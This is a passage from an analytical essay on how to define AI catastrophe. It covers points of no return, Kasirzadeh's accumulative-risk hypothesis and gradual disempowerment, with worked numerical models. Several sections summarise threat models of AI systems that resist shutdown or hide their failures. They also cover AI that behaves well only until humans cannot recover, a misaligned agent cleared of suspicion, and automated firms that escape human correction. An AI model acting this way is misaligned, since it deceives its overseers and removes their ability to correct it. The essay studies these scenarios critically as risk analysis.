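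Climate research shows that the date of a point of no return can be precise even though it depends on assumptions. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues calculated the latest year in which governments could start acting and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. The deadline is 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rises by 2 percent a year, and 2045 if it rises by 5 percent. If governments accept only a 5 percent risk of missing the target, the deadline for the slower policy was 2022.

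That last date has passed, but cutting emissions is still worthwhile because every bit of warming avoided reduces the damage. The calculation shows which target governments can no longer meet at an acceptable risk with a particular policy. Climate scientists can estimate how much carbon people can emit before missing a temperature target, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable limit for AI.

### Lost options and lasting losses

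Almost every choice closes off some options, so the concept could easily cover too much. The commenter who brought up the falling ball argued that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past. On this view, people lost some of their chance when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss against the influence people have now. That baseline, together with the requirement that people lose most of their influence, excludes ordinary path dependence. A government that adopts a poor technical standard, and so reduces the 20 points of leverage to 18, has made a mistake but hasn't reached a point of no return.

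However, a point of no return measured from the present can keep moving later. Suppose people lose 30 percent of their remaining leverage every year. If they have 20 points in 2026, they will have 14 after one year and 9.8 after two, so someone in 2026 would expect to pass the point of no return in 2028. Someone in 2028 would start from 9.8 points and expect to pass it in 2030. The point would always be two years away, even though only about half a percentage point of leverage would remain after ten years. The measure still works for planning, which can only start from the present, but treating the point as a single historical event requires a fixed starting date.

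People can also regain leverage. The comments on *AI timelines and points of no return* discuss a "soft" version of the idea, in which people could still turn AI systems off but governments no longer have the political will to do it. One commenter objected that political will comes and goes, since mass unemployment might bring opponents of AI to power, or Xi Jinping might decide that China must stop anyone from building superintelligence. The essay's author replied that the term meant a stage at which no independent will to govern remains, not a period when nobody happens to want regulation.

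That standard is better, but it makes the claim much harder to establish. Even in Kokotajlo's historical parallel, some losses lasted longer than others. Indonesia and the Philippines became independent in the 1940s, while many indigenous peoples of the Americas never got their land back.

### Recognising the point

People can pass a point of no return without anything dramatic happening. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the people in charge clear a misaligned AI called Agent-4 of suspicion. A commenter in the same discussion put the point of no return at that decision, which would have looked to those involved like the end of an investigation.

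*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several "checkpoints" at which people might still step in. They might refuse a superintelligence the resources it needs, stop short of a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off. The paper finds it unconvincing that any of these would still work once a superintelligence existed. If that is right, people have to act before the most obvious warning signs appear, such as an AI refusing to shut down.

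Checking whether people can still intervene is more practical. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides this ability into parts: seeing what AI systems are doing, tracing a harmful process to its source, having the authority to act, and interrupting the relevant systems while essential services keep running. A regulator could ask hospitals or banks to work for a day without their AI systems. If fewer institutions managed it each year, people would know that they were losing the ability to intervene, even if they could never test whether they had passed the point of no return.

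### A date for action

Climate researchers disagree about whether thresholds help people decide what to do. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the idea of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a meaningful basis for acting. A point of no return for AI could have the same drawback and could also encourage people to give up too early. In the example above, people who have passed the point can still cut the risk from 30 to 29 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today.

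For most plans, an estimate of how quickly people are losing leverage is more useful than a date for the point of no return. Suppose a researcher can finish a small project in two years, or a larger one that is twice as effective in five years. If people lose 30 percent of their remaining leverage each year, the small project will have 49 percent of the effect it would have today. The larger one will have only 17 percent of its effect, which is 34 percent of what the small project would achieve today. The researcher should choose the small project, and can do so without deciding when it will be "too late".

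Kokotajlo's recent work also emphasizes keeping options open. According to the introduction to a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his team proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the whole process reversible in the meantime.

A point of no return is therefore a date or, more often, a period for action, not a kind of catastrophe. By the test for dilution, the concept does not lower the bar, because the disaster people are trying to prevent is still extinction or something about as bad. It would if a writer counted passing the point as the disaster. In the worked example, passing the point lowers the chance of a good future from 90 to 71 percent for people who would have made the best possible effort. That is a serious loss, but it leaves them about four-fifths of their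 original chance.

The 2020 post makes this confusion more likely, because its title and opening line use the date of "AI takeover" to mean the point of no return. A reader who sees a forecast of AI takeover by 2030 will probably imagine machines in charge by then. In Kokotajlo's sense, the forecast means only that by 2030 people will have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk.

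## Accumulative risk

A date for the point of no return doesn't explain how people reached it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *Philosophical Studies*, contrasts two hypotheses about the causes.

On the decisive hypothesis, the risk from superintelligence is "the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk comes from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together, these disruptions wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

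The smaller disruptions are harms that researchers usually class as ethical or social, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses. Many people treat these harms as separate from existential risk. After the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, he told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because society might survive each harm alone but not all of them together. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate irreversibly.

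### From a small fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to divide a disaster into four stages: perturbation, propagation, cascade and transition. Suppose a bank's AI model wrongly marks down a type of bond. This is the perturbation, and it propagates when other banks' models, which rely on the same data, mark the bond down too. In the cascade, the banks sell, the price falls, the models mark the bond down further in response, and the banks sell more. The transition comes at a threshold where banks stop lending to one another and the market freezes, even though the last sale was no bigger than the ones before it.

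A decisive catastrophe can go through the same stages, but a single superintelligence causes the first disturbance and can reach almost every part of society. Each gain in computing power makes the next one easier, and nothing restrains this growth. In an accumulative catastrophe, many different AI systems cause separate disturbances, each in one area such as banking or the news, and these gradually reinforce each other. None of the systems has to be superintelligent or hostile.

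### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids with growing sophistication. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies spy on their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves for fear of being watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political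 constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and AI trading systems have made markets more volatile.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. The weakened markets crash, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to work together to restore order. Minor faults in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

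The scenario is most convincing about why the response fails. A country can usually recover from a blackout, but recovery is much harder if nobody believes official announcements and millions were already out of work. The scenario has two weaknesses as an illustration of the hypothesis, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest and might cause a disaster even in a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier damage matters. The scenario also ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, without explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

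### The same outcome by a slower route

The accumulative hypothesis does not dilute the concept of AI catastrophe under the test for dilution, because it still ends in unrecoverable collapse. It drops only Ord's requirement of a single decisive event. It requires more than the slow loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which can happen without a collapse.

Keeping the bar this high makes the hypothesis harder to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the chance to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But interconnection mainly explains how far a collapse would spread, and the objection is also about how long it would last. A global collapse would be harder to recover from than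 a local one, since no unaffected region could send help. Even so, the hypothesis needs an explanation of why people with farmland, libraries and centuries to work with would never rebuild. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) accept that irrecoverable collapse may be possible but describe its probability as extremely low.

A reader could find everything in the 2040 scenario plausible and still think that an existential catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance of a global breakdown is 20 percent, and 2 percent of such breakdowns would be permanent, the existential risk is 0.4 percent. Kasirzadeh allows for this view by mentioning a "weaker interpretation" of her idea, as accumulative *catastrophic* risk. This is fair, because it gives the less severe disaster a different name.

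### Harms that could contribute

Dilution is a greater danger when people apply the hypothesis to one particular harm. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh in arguing that AI safety researchers should not focus only on catastrophic risks. It argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI may seem like short-term problems but "are likely to have cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions". The paper's comparison of these effects to those of the Industrial Revolution supports a prediction of painful upheaval, but industrial societies survived and became much richer. There are good reasons to protect workers whether or not unemployment could end civilisation.

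Almost any harm could contribute to a collapse. Suppose mass unemployment raises the chance of an unrecoverable collapse from 0.4 to 0.5 percent. With so much at stake, this increase may justify a great deal of effort. But unemployment would still be a risk factor for existential catastrophe rather than an existential catastrophe itself. Treating it as one would be like recording every patient with high blood pressure as a stroke victim, which would greatly overstate the number of strokes.

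Kasirzadeh grants that not all social risks have existential implications, and restricts her scenario to those with "potential for significant systemic impact". The restriction is sensible, but applying it would require estimating how much each harm adds to the risk of collapse. Her list of open problems includes finding better methods for identifying critically significant disruptions.

The meaning of "accumulative" has already begun to shift. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment under "accumulative systemic risks", alongside the irreversible lock-in of today's values. Yet they also use mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic risk, which in their terminology generally allows recovery. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) cite Kasirzadeh in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, but they apply the word to harms that build up through repeated use of AI, with no collapse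 at the end. Their case study covers chatbots that keep agreeing with users, exploit their vulnerabilities, or reuse their personal information without permission.

In Haslam's terms, this is a vertical expansion of "accumulative risk". It doesn't dilute "existential catastrophe", because Li and colleagues keep the two apart and don't claim that they are equally severe. But if later writers combine the two uses, a study of flattering chatbots could be cited as evidence that civilisation is at risk.

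### How much damage is too much

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves it to others to set them. She says this would take risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and constant monitoring. The missing thresholds matter because small harms don't always accumulate. Whether they do depends on how fast people repair the damage.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let $D_t$ be the damage to society in year $t$, $s$ the new damage each year, and $r$ the share of existing damage that people repair each year. Then

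$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)\,D_t + s,$$

and the damage levels off at $s/r$. If AI adds 6 units of damage a year and people repair 20 percent, the total settles at 30. If society collapses at 50, the steady flow of harm will never cause a collapse by itself, though a sudden shock of 20 units would. Now suppose that the repair rate falls to 10 percent. The damage rises towards 60 and passes 50 after eleven years, even though AI is doing no more new harm each year than before.

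The hypothesis is therefore strongest for harms that weaken people's ability to repair other harms. Propaganda that destroys trust in courts and elections might do this, whereas a data breach probably leaves most of that ability intact. A rising count of AI incidents can't show how close society is to collapse, because it measures only $s$ and nobody knows where the threshold is.

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that her model is too complex to help predict or reduce risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the world works this way and people can monitor it. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do for systemic risk, together with centralised oversight of advanced AI. This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't show that society is near a threshold. She hopes that computer simulations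 will eventually test the idea. For now, she concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, though someone could accept this and still think both very unlikely.

### Whether AI caused it

Even after a collapse, it might be hard to say that AI was the cause. In the 2040 scenario, politicians also fail to fund a basic income, companies resist taxes, and rival powers split the world economy. If a collapse required an AI-driven cyberattack, fragile banks and widespread distrust, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Each then accounts for 100 percent of the disaster, and the shares add up to 300 percent. Calling it a banking catastrophe would be as accurate as calling it an AI catastrophe.

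A better way to estimate risk from AI is to compare the world with AI to the world without it. If the chance of an unrecoverable collapse is 0.8 percent with AI and 0.5 percent without, AI adds 0.3 percentage points. A forecaster who attributes the whole 0.8 percent to AI is including dangers that would have existed anyway. AI might also prevent some collapses, for example by helping people contain a pandemic, so the difference could be negative.

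Greaves discusses an extreme version of the attribution problem, in which someone helps a stranger cross the road and, through a long chain of accidents, this leads to a permanent tyranny a century later. It seems odd to call the good deed an existential catastrophe. One solution is to count an event as "bringing about" a loss only if the causal chain would survive small changes in the initial conditions. By this standard, one fake video in 2031 probably doesn't bring about a collapse in 2040, because it might have been harmless in slightly different circumstances. A general loss of trust in the news might bring about the collapse, if it would have had much the same effect whichever videos caused it. It therefore makes more sense to blame a broad trend in the use of AI than any one system.

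Even on a small scale, it is hard to tell whether AI caused a harm. Li and colleagues point out that using a chatbot may make people isolated, but people may also use one because they are already isolated. They discuss a four-week randomised trial in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot interaction. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Since the researchers hadn't randomised the amount of use, they couldn't conclude that heavier use caused those outcomes. Researchers studying decades of social decline would find it much harder to identify a cause, because they would have no comparable society without AI.

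### The exchange over "AI Survival Stories"

Philosophers have since debated whether the distinction changes how people should think about surviving AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

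In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh objects that this picture assumes decisive risks. She draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, sometimes calling the latter "aggregative", and uses financial crises as her main example. Banks become interconnected and gradually less resilient, nobody corrects the problem, and then a shock exposes it. No single bank causes the crisis by manipulating the world economy.

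If AI risk accumulates in this way, a technical plateau may not prevent a collapse, because widespread use of fairly limited AI could be enough to cause one. People may not get a useful warning either. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest using a serious AI accident to win support for a ban. But Vredenburgh notes that while the banking system was still robust, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter regulation. She recommends testing resilience directly. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have relied heavily on stress tests, which estimate whether banks could still meet their requirements after a sudden shock. Nobody has yet developed good equivalents for testing society's vulnerability to AI.

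Vredenburgh also argues that accumulation causes trouble for the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 percent chance of disaster, and each of 100 new AI systems independently carries a 0.05 percent chance. Each one is well within the limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is

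$$1 - 0.9995^{100} \approx 4.9\%.$$

A regulator who considers the systems one at a time will approve them all, while one who considers them together will refuse. The principle doesn't determine which regulator is right.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the distinction but say their model can handle both kinds of risk. They argue that if relatively weak AIs drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, this would not be a technical plateau, because the AIs were powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau much harder to recognise, because whether one has occurred depends on how well society copes with AI systems as well as on their abilities. Vredenburgh's practical point about institutions therefore still holds.

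They have a better answer on precaution. Each year of AI development makes another year of it more likely and embeds AI more deeply in society, so a careful regulator should count this "snowball effect" as part of the risk of going ahead now. If the total risk keeps rising, it will eventually pass any fixed limit, even if nobody can identify when. They concede that this is hard to apply in practice, and add that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on.

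Cappelen and colleagues also point out that a disaster's speed doesn't determine its outcome. A sudden nuclear war might leave survivors at bare subsistence, while AIs might gather power slowly before killing everyone at once. The second example isn't quite accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense, because it doesn't require society to become more fragile. Some histories fit both of her hypotheses. She compares accumulative risk to the steady growth of nuclear arsenals, whereas Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of decisive risk. Both comparisons work because countries build up nuclear weapons over decades but could use them within hours.

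Finally, Vredenburgh wants "existential risk" to cover futures in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing. *AI Survival Stories* counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not reduced wellbeing. Her proposal is a horizontal expansion rather than a dilution, because she means lives so bad that the outcome is on a par with extinction. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people can define the term differently for different purposes. They also doubt this outcome is likely, since AIs that took enough resources to reduce people to subsistence would probably have reason to take the rest.

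### A financial crisis with a recovery

A disaster that falls short of collapse is a hard case for these ideas. Suppose that AI trading systems at several firms sell the same assets within minutes. Banks fail in forty countries, world output falls a fifth below its expected path, and hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs. The economy then recovers steadily and returns to its earlier path after ten years.

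Most people would call this a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie probably would too, because their catastrophic category covers widespread disasters that affect about 10 percent of the world's population but allow recovery. *AI Survival Stories*, however, defines a catastrophe as AI systems killing millions of people or more. The crisis would meet that definition only if poverty and unrest killed that many people and those deaths counted as killings by AI systems.

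The crisis was not an existential catastrophe, or even part of one. If the shortfall shrank steadily from a fifth to nothing, the world lost about one year's output in total. Over 3,000 years, roughly the period *AI Survival Stories* considers, that is about 0.03 percent. Output is a crude measure, and it leaves out the people who died. But Greaves suggests that a catastrophe should count as existential only if it destroys something like 90 percent of the value of humanity's future, or perhaps 50 percent, and no reasonable correction would bring the crisis close to either figure.

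Whether the financial crisis was a near miss depends on what else could have happened. Greaves gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The world survived, but the danger was real. If the financial crisis nearly led to a nuclear war or a permanent breakdown of society, it was a near miss too. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition, a crisis that made permanent ruin likely enough would count as an existential catastrophe even if the world later recovered.

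The recovery reveals little about how close the world came to permanent collapse. Suppose an economist initially thinks it equally likely that the crisis carried a one-in-three chance of permanent collapse or almost no chance. After the recovery, her probability for the more alarming view should fall only from 50 to 40 percent. To learn more, she would have to find out whether emergency lending almost failed, whether food and electricity supplies held up, and whether any governments prepared for war. Without such evidence, there is reason to call the crisis a terrible disaster from which people recovered, but not a near miss.

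A financial crisis may make a later collapse more likely even if the economy recovers. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries while society becomes more fragile overall. For example, output could return to its previous trend while governments remained too indebted to rescue the banks again and the public no longer trusted them to try. The crisis would then have been a step towards catastrophe. But if regulators responded with better stress tests and limits on automated trading, they could leave the financial system safer than before, and the crisis would have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

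## Gradual disempowerment and degrees of control

Unlike an accumulative catastrophe, which ends in an obvious collapse, gradual disempowerment may involve no collapse at all. People could stay alive and grow richer while AI systems take over more and more of the decisions that shape the future. This framing is the most open to the charge that it dilutes the concept of catastrophe, because the alleged catastrophe could look a lot like prosperity.

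### The whimper and the production web

Two earlier essays contain much of the idea of gradual disempowerment. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano wrote that failure would probably not resemble the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He expected machine learning to be very good at achieving goals that people can measure over short periods, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and to widen the gap between those measures and what people actually want. Automated law enforcement might suppress complaints and hide its failures. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world. People could fix each measure for a while, but eventually the system would become too complex for human reasoning to correct.

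Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". People would get richer for a time, well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well, and there might be no moment when everyone recognised that something had gone wrong. In the end, human values would be "just one of many forces in the world, not even a particularly strong one". He also described a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well only until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. The whimper is harder to classify than the bang, which is plainly a catastrophe.

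The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a grimmer story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that there is no antitrust case against them, since such a case depends on harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need, and humanity dies out.

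Critch told this story in several versions. Companies automate management first in one and engineering first in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends in extinction because competitive pressure drives events whichever company takes each step, so fixing or closing one firm would achieve little. Counting extinction as an AI catastrophe clearly does not dilute the concept.

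### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, turns these stories into a general argument. It starts by observing that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the institutions also serve people because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend the money on things they want. Kulveit and his co-authors think people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

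AI could remove the need for human labor. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might eventually do almost all cognitive work better and more cheaply. A company that required human approval for each decision would lose business to one that didn't. As wages disappeared, most people would lose their spending power, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

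Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its believers has usually died out with them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could flourish without any living human believers. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A state funded by taxes on AI profits and equipped with automated police would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares it to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive.

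A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Fixing one institution can also move the problem to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

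The last step is irreversibility. To reverse the process, people would need votes that count, money, the ability to strike and some agreement about what is happening, all of which they would have been losing. A country that slowed down alone would fall behind the rest. Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once humans have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workforce could stop them from trying.

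### Who would lose control

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no real argument that AIs will collude against humans, and that American and Chinese AIs are unlikely to collude much with each other. He expects lasting checks and balances. However, the paper's argument relies on competition, not collusion, and rivalry between American and Chinese AI would make that competition fiercer. Cowen's other point, that people will own much of the AI, is a stronger objection.

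*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, develops this point. If labour earns nothing, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent, or competition among easily copied AIs might push them down to subsistence. A few people would then probably hold nearly all the power. The critic finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

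In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that in both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies and fought over them, and Jedlička expects such conflicts to divert or even reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail.

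These are good reasons to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, but they have little bearing on whether it would be a catastrophe.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome from a more extreme one. In relative disempowerment, people keep or gain wealth but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Each can occur in all three domains.

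| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Human incomes hold up or rise, but AI systems command most resources | Land, energy or food become unaffordable for humans |
| Culture | Human art and custom flourish at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce | People no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and some of it harms them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters and politicians decide little | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

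The paper judges the milder outcome less harshly for culture than for the economy. Its cultural example is the Indigenous peoples of North America, who are marginal within modern states but whose art is in some ways more elaborate and more widely available than ever. It concedes that a similar future for human culture "is not obviously bad in and of itself". But it calls relative disempowerment in the economy "an enormous loss of human potential", even if the quality of life never falls below today's, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its chosen ends.

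This second judgement is the one open to the charge of dilution. It also fits poorly with the paper's summary of its own argument, which uses the term "existential catastrophe" just after mentioning that even "basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". A reader could take the catastrophe to be either destitution or the loss of control that comes before it, and the paper contains an argument for each.

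The first argument is that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment. AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, governments would stop protecting citizens they had no use for, and people would end up poor, oppressed or dead. On this argument, relative disempowerment is only a step towards catastrophe, so the concept of catastrophe does not change. But proponents have to show that relative disempowerment would lead to the absolute kind.

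The second argument is that relative disempowerment is itself a catastrophic loss. It relies on Ord's standard, which counts even a comfortable future as an existential catastrophe if very little of humanity's potential remains. The paper's extreme case, in which "almost all economic activity" goes to AI projects that mean nothing to humans, meets this standard. The standard would not be met if people's share of the world's economic influence fell from nearly all to half.

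### A smaller share of a larger economy

If the economy grows by a factor $G$ and people end up with a share $s$ of it, their resources compared with today are

$$H = G \times s.$$

Suppose people start with 100 percent of the economy, and it then grows a thousandfold. They end up with ten times as much as they began with if their share falls to 1 percent, the same amount if it falls to 0.1 percent, and a tenth as much if it falls to 0.01 percent. They have lost at least 99 percent of their relative influence in all three cases, but in the first they are rich and in the last many of them may be hungry.

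These futures could look alike for some time. If the growth takes ninety years, the economy expands by about 8 percent a year. If the human share falls to 1 percent over that period, it shrinks by 5 percent a year, and human incomes rise by 2.6 percent a year throughout, a rate most governments today would welcome. If the share instead falls to 0.01 percent, it shrinks by just under 10 percent a year, and incomes fall by about 2.5 percent a year.

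Relative disempowerment stays relative only while the economy grows fast enough to make up for people's falling share. If growth eventually stopped but the share kept shrinking by 5 percent a year, people would lose their whole tenfold gain in 45 years. If the share settled at 1 percent, they would keep the gain indefinitely. The first argument for calling relative disempowerment catastrophic therefore depends on whether anything would stop the decline. Secure property rights might, and so might AI systems that gave some weight to human welfare. Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons to expect continued pressure, but they don't show that it would never ease.

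Some resources, such as land, can't grow with the economy. If humans and AI systems each spend the same fraction of their income on land, a group with 1 percent of the income can afford 1 percent of the land, however large the economy is. If people were that group, they could be ten times richer on average than they are today and still have too little land to grow today's food supply. They might have plentiful entertainment and cheap expert advice but very expensive bread. But people own the land to begin with, so they would lose it only if they sold it or lost the power to enforce their claims.

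The average also hides how unevenly resources are distributed. If the richest 1 percent of people owned 99 percent of resources in the case where humans have ten times today's total, everyone else would have, on average, about a tenth of today's average income. That would be relative disempowerment for humanity as a whole and absolute disempowerment for most people in it, which is roughly what the critics who expect a concentration of power have in mind. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), by contrast, accepts that losing control would be very bad for "a unified 'humanity'", but argues that almost all individuals already live without much influence and might hardly notice the difference.

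### Where to put the threshold

How much of their share of resources people can lose before the loss counts as a catastrophe depends on what makes the future valuable. One view is that human welfare matters, and that extra resources improve it less and less. A simple version assumes that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so going from ten times today's level to a hundred times adds no more than going from today's level to ten times. The other view is that value rises in proportion to resources. Someone might hold this because twice the resources could support twice as many good lives, and each life counts equally.

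The table applies both views to the economy that has grown a thousandfold. It shows how much people would miss of the possible improvement on today, assuming AI systems use the rest for nothing of value.

| Human share | Human resources compared with today | Improvement lost if value is proportional to resources | Improvement lost if each tenfold increase adds equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 times | none | none |
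| 10% | 100 times | 90% | 33% |
| 1% | 10 times | 99% | 67% |
| 0.1% | the same | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | one-tenth | more than 100% | more than 100% |

If an existential catastrophe requires losing 90 percent of the possible improvement, the proportional view puts the threshold at a share of about 10 percent, where people are a hundred times richer than today. The 90 percent figure is close to the higher of those Greaves suggested. On the welfare view, the threshold is a share of about 0.2 percent, where people are only twice as rich as today. The two thresholds differ by a factor of fifty, even though both sides agree on how severe a catastrophe has to be.

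The disagreement about a given share grows on a cosmic scale. If humanity could eventually command $10^{20}$ times today's resources, a permanent share of 1 percent would lose 99 percent of the value on the proportional view but only 10 percent on the welfare view. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future as a likely result of the current course of AI development. In that future, humans survive with whatever quality of life relatively modest resources allow, but they receive only a tiny part of the "cosmic endowment", meaning everything that a civilisation spreading through space could use. Two people who fully accept this forecast could still disagree about whether it describes a triumph or an existential catastrophe.

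The Alignment Forum critic reaches a similar point after trying to build the strongest case for the theory he criticises. In his scenario, about twenty companies and several rival blocs develop AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that give them a little value and divert more than 99 percent of resources to the systems' own projects. New ideologies develop to excuse this. Nobody dies, and a few clear-sighted people keep control of their own wealth, but they hold less than 1 percent of the total. He notes that this may not be enough to secure most of the future's value if value is proportional to resources. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

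The welfare view fits the way people usually think about money, but it implies that a future with a million times as many happy people might be only slightly better than one without the extra people. The proportional view avoids this, but it implies that a world where everyone is a hundred times richer is a borderline disaster. Ord's definition doesn't settle which view is right, because it doesn't specify how potential depends on resources.

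The table also assumes that the AI systems' own projects have no value. If those projects were half as valuable as what humans would have done with the same resources, a human share of 1 percent would mean losing 49.5 percent of the value on the proportional view, instead of 99 percent, which is well below the 90 percent threshold. Anyone who thinks that AI systems could have worthwhile lives, or could carry on projects that humans would admire, should accept a lower human share before calling the outcome a catastrophe.

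How much potential people have lost depends on the best future they could realistically have reached, so the human share of the economy measures the loss only if the economy in that future would have been as large as the actual one. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and people keep 1 percent of it, which is ten times today's resources. If the economy would have grown only tenfold had they refused to hand anything over to AI, they have lost no wealth compared with that alternative, although they have lost control. If they could instead have had the thousandfold economy with AI that served them faithfully, they have lost 99 percent of it.

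### Control without making the decisions

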